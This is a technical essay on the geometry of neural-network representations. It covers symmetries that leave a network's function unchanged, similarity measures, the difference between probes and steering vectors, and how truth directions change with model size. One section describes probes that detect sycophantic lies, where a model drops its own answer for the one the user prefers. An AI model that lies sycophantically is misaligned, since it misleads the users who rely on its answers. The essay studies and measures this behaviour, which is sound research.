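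Imitating any reference takes at most 4,949 neurons for 100 inputs and 499,499 for 1,000. Imitating another network with the same activation function takes at most as many extra neurons as that network has.

The result is also limited because affinely dependent inputs can restrict the geometry, and a layer that receives vectors of 7,168 numbers can have at most 7,169 affinely independent inputs. Theiss and colleagues give the example of the inputs −1, 0 and 1. A ReLU neuron that is active at −1 and 1 is also active at 0, so no ReLU network can make −1 and 1 similar to each other while keeping 0 dissimilar to both. For a reference with that pattern, the correlation never rises above zero.

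### Why comparing only similarities does not help

Similarity measures such as RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are unaffected by rotations, so they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. But adding, duplicating or scaling neurons changes the distances between representations, and therefore changes these measures. Neighbour overlap can change too. For example, in the diagonal XOR network, (1, 1) is the nearest neighbour of (−1, −1), but in the enlarged version it is the farthest input.

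A measure that allows for any linear map between two networks would not be affected by scaling or duplication, but added neurons would still affect it. Braun and colleagues used regression to predict one linear network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on whether the networks carried information irrelevant to their tasks, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

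A probe can also find a direction that the network does not use. The diagonal XOR network gives (−1, −1) and (1, 1) the same hidden activations, so no probe can tell them apart. In the enlarged network, a linear probe could separate them perfectly by reading an idle neuron, and the idle neurons would also dominate the principal components. Steering along those directions would do nothing, so interventions can expose idle features. Deleting the character-count subspace in Claude 3.5 Haiku disrupted its line breaks, which shows that at least part of the subspace was in use. It does not establish the exact shape of the curve, because scaling can turn a circle into an ellipse without affecting the output.

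### Choosing the cheapest version

Geometry could still be informative if something made networks settle on one version out of all those that compute the same function. Both groups examine a preference for small numbers. Theiss and colleagues consider the version with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases,

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\lVert b\rVert^2+\lVert A\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $W$ and $A$ collect all the incoming and readout weights. This rule eliminates idle neurons, since setting their incoming weights to zero costs nothing. In the XOR example, the two idle neurons raise the sum from 4 to 204. The rule also settles the scale. A neuron with one incoming weight of 1 and a readout weight of 1 contributes 2 to the sum, while the equivalent neuron with weights of 10 and 0.1 contributes about 100. Duplicates may remain, but two copies with weights of 0.71 contribute the same amount as the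 original, both to the sum and to the similarity matrix.

Under conditions that all six types of XOR solution meet, the most efficient implementation of a function has a unique similarity matrix, whatever the network's width. This matrix has no auxiliary part and weights each essential feature in proportion to its contribution to the function.

This answers the objection only in part, because the rule selects among networks with the same function, not among functions that solve the same task. The diagonal and anti-diagonal networks both have a sum of 4, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them, and ordinary training produced both families in similar numbers.

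The result also depends on which quantity is minimised. Braun and colleagues compared minimising the weights with minimising a combination of hidden activations and readout weights. In linear networks each rule gives a unique similarity matrix, but the two matrices generally differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. For the hierarchy task, minimising the combination gave a matrix that reflected only the hierarchy, while minimising the weights gave one that also reflected the statistics of the inputs.

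Good performance doesn't favour a cheap version. In linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs requires a geometry that reflects the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does. If small random errors disturb both matrices, suitably scaled, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\Big),$$

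where $X$ holds the $P$ inputs and $c$ does not depend on which solution the network uses. The most robust networks are therefore exactly those with the smallest combination of activations and readout weights. In the digit networks, most ways of adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons likewise left test error unchanged without noise but made it rise faster once the weights became noisy.

### When the task leaves no room

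*Contravariance Theory* starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task without waste should resemble each other. A ReLU neuron is "used" if the inputs fall on both sides of its boundary and its output affects the next layer. Suppose that at each of two adjacent layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one network's values before the nonlinear step into the other's. Then every used neuron in one network must match a neuron in the other, up to scale. The intuition is that a used neuron puts a bend in the next layer's values, and an affine map can't remove or move a bend.

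If a layer of $d$ neurons must use at least $m$ of them to solve the task to a given accuracy, the share of matching neurons is at least $m/d$. For example, if a task required using 3,000 neurons in a layer of 4,000, at least 75% of the neurons would match.

A further theorem assumes agreement only at the output, rather than at both layers. If the outputs of two minimal networks agree up to an affine map, so do their earlier layers, except for a set of weights with probability zero. A network is minimal, roughly, if no neuron's responses match a combination of the others' responses.

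These theorems don't contradict the constructions of Theiss and colleagues, which depend on neurons that the theorems leave out. The theorems exclude idle neurons, count duplicates once, and allow matching neurons to differ in scale. In the example with a 75% match, the 1,000 unmatched neurons could still dominate the similarity matrix.

XOR is a harder test because two hidden neurons are the fewest that can solve it, so neither network has a redundant neuron. The networks' outputs agree on all four inputs, but their geometries differ. This is possible because $|x_2-x_1|+|x_1+x_2|$ is always 2 on those inputs, so either pair of neurons can replace the other. The theory's minimality condition has to exclude coincidences like this. They should become rarer as a task includes more varied inputs, which is a reason to expect more geometric agreement between language models than between toy networks.

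The dispute then depends on how close real networks are to minimal. *Contravariance Theory* argues that $m/d$ is probably not tiny in large language models, because larger models keep getting better at prediction, so they must be using much of their extra capacity. Theiss and colleagues reply that if models grow along with the difficulty of their tasks, the number of possible solutions need not shrink. Better predictions show that a larger model uses some of its additional neurons, but it may not use all of them. In one of Theiss and colleagues' XOR examples, adding a single feature transformed the similarity matrix.

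For transformers, the theory implies matching neurons inside MLPs and matching heads in attention, but no privileged axes in the residual stream. It guarantees only that residual streams agree up to an affine map, which can change angles and distances. When the final agreement is only approximate, the guarantee also weakens with depth, because the squared error can grow by a factor of $L^2$ at each layer. If $L$ were 1.1, sixty layers would multiply the squared error by about 93,000. The paper doesn't estimate $L$ for real models.

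### What the outputs settle

Researchers can prove more about a language model's last layer. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known result about models whose output is a softmax of inner products. If two such models have final vectors of the same width and give every token the same probability after every text, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. The result assumes a diversity condition, meaning that the text vectors span the whole space and so do the differences between token vectors.

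Under the diversity condition, token vectors differ in every direction, so no dimension is idle. The result is therefore compatible with the freedom to add neurons elsewhere. The linear map between the two models can still change distances and angles, so even identical outputs don't guarantee a high RSA or CKA score. Fixing the distances would require an additional rule, such as a preference for small weights.

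The result requires two models to have exactly the same outputs, which separately trained models never do, and it can fail when the outputs are only close. Next-token training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence approaches zero even though no linear map brings their activations close together. Both models become almost certain of the same token, so their other differences hardly affect the divergence.

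For example, suppose there are only three possible tokens and two models both give "Paris" a probability of almost 1. One gives "London" a probability of a millionth and "Rome" a trillionth, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.000014. But if each model's logits (its scores before the softmax) are shifted to average zero, the two models' logits for "London" differ by 13.8.

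Nielsen and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the logits themselves,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' centred logits. They prove that if this distance is small enough compared with how much the logits vary, the final activations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee only if no token is too improbable. If both models give every token a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below a third, then

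$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}} .$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/100,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 53 million. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved much.

The difference between KL divergence and logit distance also matters in practice. Small image models trained with KL divergence to copy a larger model's outputs matched its predictions but could lose concepts that a linear probe had found in the larger model, while those trained with logit distance preserved the concepts much better. Language models normally train on the kind of loss that gives the weaker guarantee, and none of these results covers the middle layers.

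Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, proposes measuring activations by their effect on the output. For a small change $\delta h$ to an activation vector, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h ,$$

where $G$ comes from the model's weights and its activations for that text. In 99 measurements on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the median ratio of the actual change to the predicted one was 1.000. Measured this way, a change to an idle feature has length zero, and scaling a neuron makes no difference because its readout weights compensate. Distances between output distributions also agreed better across ten models than distances between middle-layer activations did, with average rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.62.

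Defining distances by a network's outputs avoids the sceptical objection by making geometry a property of the function. But such distances can't distinguish two models that reach the same outputs by different intermediate steps, and many interpretability researchers want to know about those steps.

### From what is possible to what training produces

The theorems about adding, duplicating and scaling describe how a network's geometry could change, not how training changes it. Theiss and colleagues prove them for networks with one hidden layer, and don't claim that their operations generate every network with the same function. In deeper networks, there may be other ways to change the geometry without changing the function.

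Parts of the argument carry over to transformers. An MLP can contain idle or duplicated neurons without any change in its output. Some invertible changes of coordinates also leave a transformer's function unchanged, including one that affects how attention compares positions. The residual stream allows less freedom, because the model rescales each vector by its overall length before a layer uses it. Simply adding a large component that no layer uses would change the function, because it would shrink all the other components by an amount that varies from text to text.

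There are also reasons to doubt that training would leave a strong idle feature in place. If the feature could reduce the model's errors, training would give it a nonzero readout weight, so it would stop being idle. If it couldn't, weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step, would tend to weaken it. In experiments so far, researchers had to create the most extreme mismatches deliberately. Braun and colleagues' digit network, trained from small starting weights, had a similarity matrix that reflected the ten digits until a separate optimisation turned its activations into elephant shapes.

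The XOR networks are the exception, because nobody pushed them towards either family and random starting weights alone produced two geometries for one task. But they learned from only four inputs, and large models trained on broad data do resemble one another to some extent. *Contravariance Theory* suggests estimating a trained network's spare capacity by pruning its neurons, narrowing its layers or retraining it at smaller widths.

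## Which changes of coordinates an interpretation must survive

Compensating changes to a network's weights can alter the distances between its activations without affecting its outputs. Anyone who reports such a distance therefore has to decide whether the original and altered versions count as the same representation. Yao and colleagues argue that this decision is part of the claim. Counting more kinds of change as leaving the representation the same lets a finding cover more models, but makes it less informative about each of them.

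### Three families of changes

Yao and colleagues consider changes of the form

$$h' = Ah + t,$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed shift. If $A$ can be any invertible matrix, the change is affine. If $A$ only rotates or reflects the space and enlarges it by one overall factor, the change is a similarity, and if that factor is 1 it is an isometry. Each family is a group in the mathematical sense, so combining two of its changes, or undoing one, gives another change in the same family.

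Isometries preserve lengths, distances and angles. Similarities preserve angles and the ratios between distances, but not lengths. Affine changes preserve much less, though points on a line stay on a line, parallel lines stay parallel, and a set of points still spans the same number of dimensions.

Researchers comparing models can allow too many changes of coordinates or too few. Suppose they allow every invertible linear map and compare two models of width 7,168 on 1,000 sentences. If the sentences' vectors are linearly independent in each model, some invertible map turns one model's activations exactly into the other's, so even unrelated models match perfectly. If researchers allow only isometries, two models whose activations have the same arrangement at different scales count as different.

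The table lists the widest family of coordinate changes that each common quantity survives. A number survives a change if it stays the same, and a direction survives if it moves along with the activations.

| Quantity | Widest family | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions the centred activations span (rank) | Affine | Depends only on which vectors are combinations of others |
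| What a given linear probe reads | Affine | Its weights can change to compensate |
| Cosine between two directions | Similarity | Stretching changes angles |
| Leading principal components | Similarity | Stretching changes which directions vary most |
| CKA and neighbour overlap | Similarity | Both depend on relative distances or angles |
| Length of a vector (norm) | Isometry | Enlarging the space changes it |
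| Probe weights trained with a penalty on their size | Isometry | The penalty depends on length |
| Codes from a newly trained sparse autoencoder | Isometry | Training measures reconstruction error as a distance |

After an affine change of coordinates, one can adjust the encoder and decoder of an existing sparse autoencoder so that its codes stay exactly the same. But stretching the space gives some reconstruction errors more weight, so an autoencoder trained in the new coordinates may learn a different dictionary.

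The quantities that survive the most changes of coordinates can carry almost no information. Describing Claude 3.5 Haiku's 150 character counts takes six principal components, but stretching the space unevenly could change that number, so it holds only up to similarity transformations. The exact rank survives every affine change, but for 150 noisy averages it would almost certainly be 149, whatever the shape of the curve.

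### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Researchers often compare a steering vector with a linear probe's weights, or use one in place of the other, although the two transform differently under a change of coordinates.

A steering vector $v$ is a displacement, such as the difference between two activations $h_2-h_1$. The shift $t$ cancels in the difference, so $v$ becomes $Av$. A probe $w$ has to keep giving the same reading, which requires $w'\cdot Av = w\cdot v$ for every $v$. The only solution is

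$$w' = A^{-\top}w,$$

the inverse transpose of $A$ times $w$. (A shift also changes the probe's constant term.) Stretching the first of two axes by 3 shows the difference.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement $v_1$ | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Displacement $v_2$ | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probe $w$ | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| Reading from $v_1$ | 2 | 2 |
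| Reading from $v_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between $w$ and $v_1$ | 1 | 0.6 |

The two displacements are no longer perpendicular, but the probe distinguishes them as well as before. The probe and $v_1$ started as the same list of numbers but now point in different directions.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors works the same way in all coordinates, except the rule that always returns zero. An inner product, such as the causal inner product, supplies a rule, but lengths remain a problem. Enlarging the whole space tenfold turns $v_1$ into (10, 10) and $w$ into (0.1, 0.1). The directions still agree, but adding $w$ now moves an activation only a hundredth as far as adding $v_1$.

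Researchers can avoid the length problem by stating a scale. Kenneth Li and others, in a method that Yao and colleagues discuss, normalised a direction and multiplied it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. If the activations all become ten times larger, so does the standard deviation, and the intervention stays the same size relative to the activations.

### What the architecture rules out

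Researchers must treat a change to the weights as a redescription if the model still computes exactly the same function, and they may treat other changes that way too. If a measured quantity changes when the weights change but the function stays the same, it describes one set of weights rather than the function.

Attention gives the clearest case. Each attention score depends on the inner product of a query $q$, which one learned matrix computes from the vector at the current position, and a key $k$, which another computes from the vector at a position the head can attend to. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$,

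$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top}k)=q\cdot k,$$

so someone can build $\Lambda$ into the weights for queries and its inverse transpose into the weights for keys without affecting any score. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this among the standard symmetries of transformers.

The stretching example applies if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are keys and $w$ is a query. Stretching changes the cosine between the keys from 0 to 0.8 but leaves the attention scores at 2 and 0, so the cosine has no meaning on its own.

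Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Most choices of $\Lambda$ would interfere with these rotations, but Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still have its own rotation and scale. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 such scales, so cosines between keys are still arbitrary.

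This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that uses cosines between keys to decide which tokens to drop from a model's memory. Two copies of a model that behave identically could drop different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between keys by their effect on attention scores instead:

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2=\mathbb{E}_q\big[(q\cdot(k_1-k_2))^2\big].$$

If $w$ is the only query, this distance is 2 both before and after the stretch.

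Some models normalise queries and keys before taking their inner product, and *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the formula. In these models, most stretching of the coordinates before normalisation would change the scores, because it would change the lengths by which the model divides. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out that normalisation also removes most of the information that the lengths carried, such as how selectively a token attends. After normalising, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Doubling a gain for queries and halving the matching gain for keys leaves the scores unchanged but can change the cosines between the final keys.

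### What the residual stream allows

None of these changes inside a head affects the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust angles there. The residual stream has symmetries of its own, and the normalisation before each layer limits them. A common version is RMSNorm,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}},$$

which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain from the list $\gamma$.

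Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, first move the normalization gains into the weights that follow, without changing the function the model computes. The whole residual stream can then be rotated or reflected, and rescaled by a single factor, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it change to match. Normalization divides out the scale, and the next weights undo the rotation or reflection. Stretching only the first axis by a factor of 3 doesn't work, because it makes (1, 0) three times as long and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Normalization would then divide these two vectors by different amounts, and no fixed weights could correct for that.

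The residual stream therefore allows similarity transformations, which preserve cosines but not lengths. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share the same rotation, so cosines between vectors from different layers are also preserved. The derivation assumes a single residual stream, and a model with four, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need a separate derivation.

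It also matters where researchers record a vector. Just after the gains, angles are arbitrary again, because some gains could be larger and the next weights correspondingly smaller. The model applies its output matrix to vectors that come after the final gains, so the angle between the gender and French directions could change without changing any prediction.

Interpretations based on single coordinates are even less secure than those based on angles. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) leaves the gains in place and finds that the only changes of coordinates then allowed are reordering them and flipping their signs. Coordinate 17 in one copy of a model could therefore match coordinate 203 in another with its sign flipped. Sweeney relabelled a 1.5-billion-weight model this way and transferred a small trained add-on for classifying sentiment.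 Its accuracy was 94.4% when the transfer accounted for both order and signs, and 52.3% when it ignored the signs.

These symmetries also account for some of the differences between separately trained models. Li and Shen searched for changes of coordinates that would align pairs of language models, then averaged their weights. At 160 million weights, the averaged models predicted text almost as well as the originals. At billions of weights, averaging still made the predictions slightly worse.

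### What could make an angle meaningful

An angle that stays the same under these changes is a property of the model, but it may still be unrelated to how the model works. Researchers have looked to normalisation, the optimiser and the output for a reason to think the two are related.

The most direct argument for the ordinary inner product is that normalisation uses it to compute each vector's length. Suppose a residual vector has length 10 and someone adds a steering vector of length 5. If the two are perpendicular, the new length is about 11.2, so after normalisation everything already in the vector is about 11% smaller than it would have been without steering. If they point the same way, it is a third smaller. The angle between an activation and a steering vector therefore affects what later layers receive. But this effect is only on overall scale, and it doesn't explain why the angle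 between the directions for two concepts should reflect how the concepts are related.

Researchers also disagree about how much protection normalisation gives. Picozzi argues that a network can behave the same way after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so angles between activations have no special status. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested this on small image classifiers by transforming the last hidden layer and adjusting the classifier's weights to compensate. For handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but cosines changed by 0.13 on average and each image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

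I think both sides are right about different questions. Someone can stretch the coordinates of the residual stream and keep the model's behaviour the same by replacing RMSNorm with a version that undoes the stretch, but the model is then no longer a standard transformer. Angles in the residual stream therefore depend on both the function the model computes and its architecture.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, is a less obvious candidate for what makes some coordinates special. If rotations make no difference, no single coordinate should stand out, yet in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. The extreme values remained when they changed the normalisation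 to treat all rotations alike. Rotating the finished model hardly affected its predictions, so rounding errors did not explain the values either. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed just as well, and its residual stream no longer had unusual coordinates.

They suspected that Adam was the cause. This widely used optimiser scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates used to store the weights. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later supported this with an experiment in which a 12-million-weight language model trained with plain gradient descent did not develop special coordinates.

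Adam also affects which function a model learns. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices, which rotations can't change, differed by 56%.

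Training's bias toward some equivalent versions of a network comes from how a computer happens to store the weights and is unrelated to what the text means. Even if it is consistent, this bias is therefore weak support for reading the geometry. It can also distort cosines. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if both also have a third coordinate of 20, their cosine is 0.995. Subtracting the average activation removes a constant like this, which is one reason to report whether an analysis did so.

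Picozzi's matrix $G$ offers a principled, output-based alternative to the ordinary inner product. It measures a small change to an activation by its effect on the next-token probabilities, which can differ greatly between changes of equal length. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) uses this measure to decide which directions to delete from the residual stream. Removing 10% of the width of Llama 3.1 8B this way gave a KL divergence of 0.40 from the original model's predictions, compared with 0.75 for an earlier method that deletes the directions along which activations vary least.

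$G$ also gives a rule for turning probes into steering vectors. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs". For the same change in verb form, steering with the ordinary inner product disturbed the model's other predictions 1.8 times as much as steering with $G$ in the median case. The ordinary inner product did better in about 30% of cases.

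This is a good reason to use $G$ when the aim is to change the output, but a weaker reason to use it for measuring angles between concepts in general. $G$ is different for every text, so two fixed directions can be perpendicular in one sentence and not in another. Researchers can average $G$ over many prompts, but the angle then depends on which prompts they choose.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes two sets of coordinates for the same output predictions, and a straight line in one is generally curved in the other. The midpoint between two predictions also depends on the coordinates. For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the first scores the same as the second for one text and 4 higher for another. The first token's probability is then 50% for one text and 98% for the other. The midpoint is 88% if we average the score differences and 74% if we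 average the probabilities.

### What a geometric claim has to state

Lee and colleagues require a testable claim to name the model, the layer and the feature, among other things, but they do not specify which changes of coordinates the claim must survive. Yao and colleagues would also have the claim state what kind of object it concerns (such as a displacement, a probe or a subspace), how the researcher obtained that object, exactly where in the layer the activations came from, and which family of coordinate changes leaves the conclusion intact. They recommend stating the widest such family, since a narrower one makes the claim weaker than it needs to be.

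An analysis with several steps is generally guaranteed to survive only the changes of coordinates that every step survives. Suppose a researcher finds a direction by subtracting averages, compares it with others by cosine, and then chooses a steering strength by length. The first step works under any affine change, but the whole procedure is guaranteed only under isometries.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the geometry of the one set of weights that training produced is a fact, whatever the alternatives might have been. But they argue that any further claim about this geometry requires showing that it recurs across random starting weights and training runs.

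In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the claim that the days of the week form a loop in calendar order survives any affine change of coordinates, so it could also hold in a model with quite different angles. The claim that neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart around the loop is more specific, but survives only similarities. It can still be a claim about the model, because the residual stream of a standard transformer allows no changes of coordinates beyond similarities. "Tuesday is 5 units from Monday" would be a claim about the model only if the researcher also gave a scale, such as the typical length of an activation at that layer.

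## Whether the geometry inside a model gets simpler as it grows

Researchers can compare shapes such as the weekday loop across models of different sizes. As models grow, the geometry might get simpler because one direction replaces several, directions for different concepts overlap less, or activations occupy fewer dimensions. Many studies measure only how accurately a probe can read a concept, which can improve without the geometry becoming any simpler.

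### Truth directions from 7 to 72 billion weights

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", to three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and plotted the resulting activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both kinds of statement.

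Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract concepts. A smaller model might instead represent something like close association, which correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China". But the plots show only the directions of greatest variation, so a general truth direction could exist in the 13B model without being visible in them. Other results suggest that this direction does exist. Probes trained on the two kinds of comparison classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in both the 13B and the 70B model.

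They also added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. In the table, 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled the false statements true with as much confidence as it did true ones.

| Text used to find the direction | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.81 |
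| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The larger model looks much better when the direction comes from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. When the direction is the difference between the average true and average false activations, the one from the city statements works about equally well in both models. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from other features that overlap with truth, so its improvement could mean that such features interfere less in the 70B model, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The direction in the last row also complicates any claim about truth, because adding it had a large effect in both models even though it separates likely from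 unlikely text and often classifies true statements badly.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. They set a low standard, counting a probe as carrying over if it did better than chance (an AUC above 0.5). The probes carried over on none of the topics in LLaMA-2 7B, four in LLaMA-2 13B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-trained version of that 70B model. The newer 8B model matched the older 13B one, and instruction training added one topic, as did going from 8B to 70B, so Bao and colleagues relate the trend to general capability.

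The choice of layer could explain some of this trend. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, probes trained on plain statements classified new plain statements almost perfectly but misclassified almost all negated ones. In the middle layers, they classified both correctly. At layer 12, a direction that reverses with "not" and one that doesn't each accounted for about a third of the variation related to truth. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the base version of this model, so their probes might have worked on more topics at a later layer.

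Poulis and colleagues also found that truth becomes readable later, and less reliably across tasks, when a statement requires several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list are in Germany. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, so larger models might do better.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, made a much finer comparison, using seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and up to a million labelled examples. Their statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the US armed forces someone served in. They defined the error as 1 minus the AUC. It fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, roughly following

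$$E(N)=0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. In four other model families, the cut ranged from 7 to 24%. These figures are for a probe that reads all layers, but the errors of a linear probe reading one layer also fell as a power of model size.

This is good evidence that truth becomes easier to read, but not that its geometry becomes simpler. Larger models contain information about more facts, and no probe can recover the truth of a statement if the model has no information about it. The number of labelled examples the probe needs is more suggestive of simpler geometry. To get halfway from the error of guessing to its best error, the probe needed about 8,200 examples on the smallest model and 240 on the largest, even though the largest model's wider vectors give the probe more weights to fit. Truth may therefore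 stand out more clearly from everything else in the larger model.

Extra width can also make a probe look better than it is. In 8,192 dimensions, a linear probe with an adjustable threshold can split 8,193 affinely independent vectors into any two groups, even random ones. With 8,193 or fewer such examples, accuracy on the training statements therefore doesn't show whether the probe works, and it has to be tested on new statements.

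Other properties show less of a trend. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports how well probes could read information that the prompt had just supplied. In the Pythia family, the probes did little better than chance on the models with 160 and 410 million weights. From 1 billion weights up, their accuracy stayed between 0.65 and 0.71.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) comes closer to measuring simplicity. Two of its measures are how well a classifier trained under some conditions works under others and how parallel the differences between conditions are. Across 11 open models, their rank correlations with model size were 0.49 and 0.40, neither statistically significant. With only 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have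 missed a moderate trend.

### One truth direction or several

If truth were a single direction in a large model, a probe trained on one kind of falsehood should detect the others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) also worked well on the other four. But they scored an AUC of about 0.55, where chance is 0.5, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers.

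Training on all the kinds together produced a direction that worked for all of them. When the researchers removed it and trained again, they found a perpendicular direction that also worked, and the first five directions were all accurate across kinds. After removing four of them, they could still find directions that worked for only one kind. This 70B model therefore represents truth in several dimensions, some shared across kinds and some specific to one.

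Probes trained on other kinds of truth failed on sycophantic lies to a similar degree in the 8B and 70B Llama models. Their AUC on these lies was 0.74 in both base versions, and 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions, so chat training changed the result much more than size did.

Ying and colleagues also asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation. A cosine weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test activations, accounted for 98%:

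$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma b}} .$$

For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the variance of the activations is 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is (25 − 1)/(25 + 1), or 0.92. The probes' scores on real inputs are similar because the probes differ only in the sign of their second component, and the inputs vary little along that axis.

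This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it stays the same under every affine change of coordinates. But the 98% is less surprising because the weighted cosine is a correlation. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a successful probe will usually succeed too.

Ordinary cosines may therefore exaggerate how separate truth directions are. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models with up to 8 billion weights. No cosine exceeded 0.31, and the highest was in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the Llama and Qwen models below 3B, all cosines had absolute values under 0.16. This could be an early sign that the directions converge as models grow, but the evidence comes from a single larger model.

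Some negative results don't rest on low cosine similarity alone. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also tested probes on seven datasets and found that they didn't transfer between tasks, even when trained on a mixture of tasks. Ying and colleagues' joint training succeeded with a different set of examples, so whether a general truth direction appears can depend on which examples researchers include.

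### What extra width can do

Theory gives one reason to expect cleaner geometry in wider models. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, twice that of Llama-3.1-8B (4,096). If features had random directions, doubling the width $d$ would reduce the overlaps between them as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine between two directions | $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.016 | 0.011 |
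| Largest cosine among a million directions | about $2\sqrt{\ln m/d}$, with $m$ = 1,000,000 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Typical interference from 100 active features | $\sqrt{k/d}$, with $k$ = 100 | 0.156 | 0.110 |

At the larger width, the largest cosine and the typical interference each fall by about 29%, but both could rise again if the model learns more features. The largest cosine would return to 0.116 only with a trillion directions, but the typical interference would return to 0.156 with just 200 simultaneously active features.

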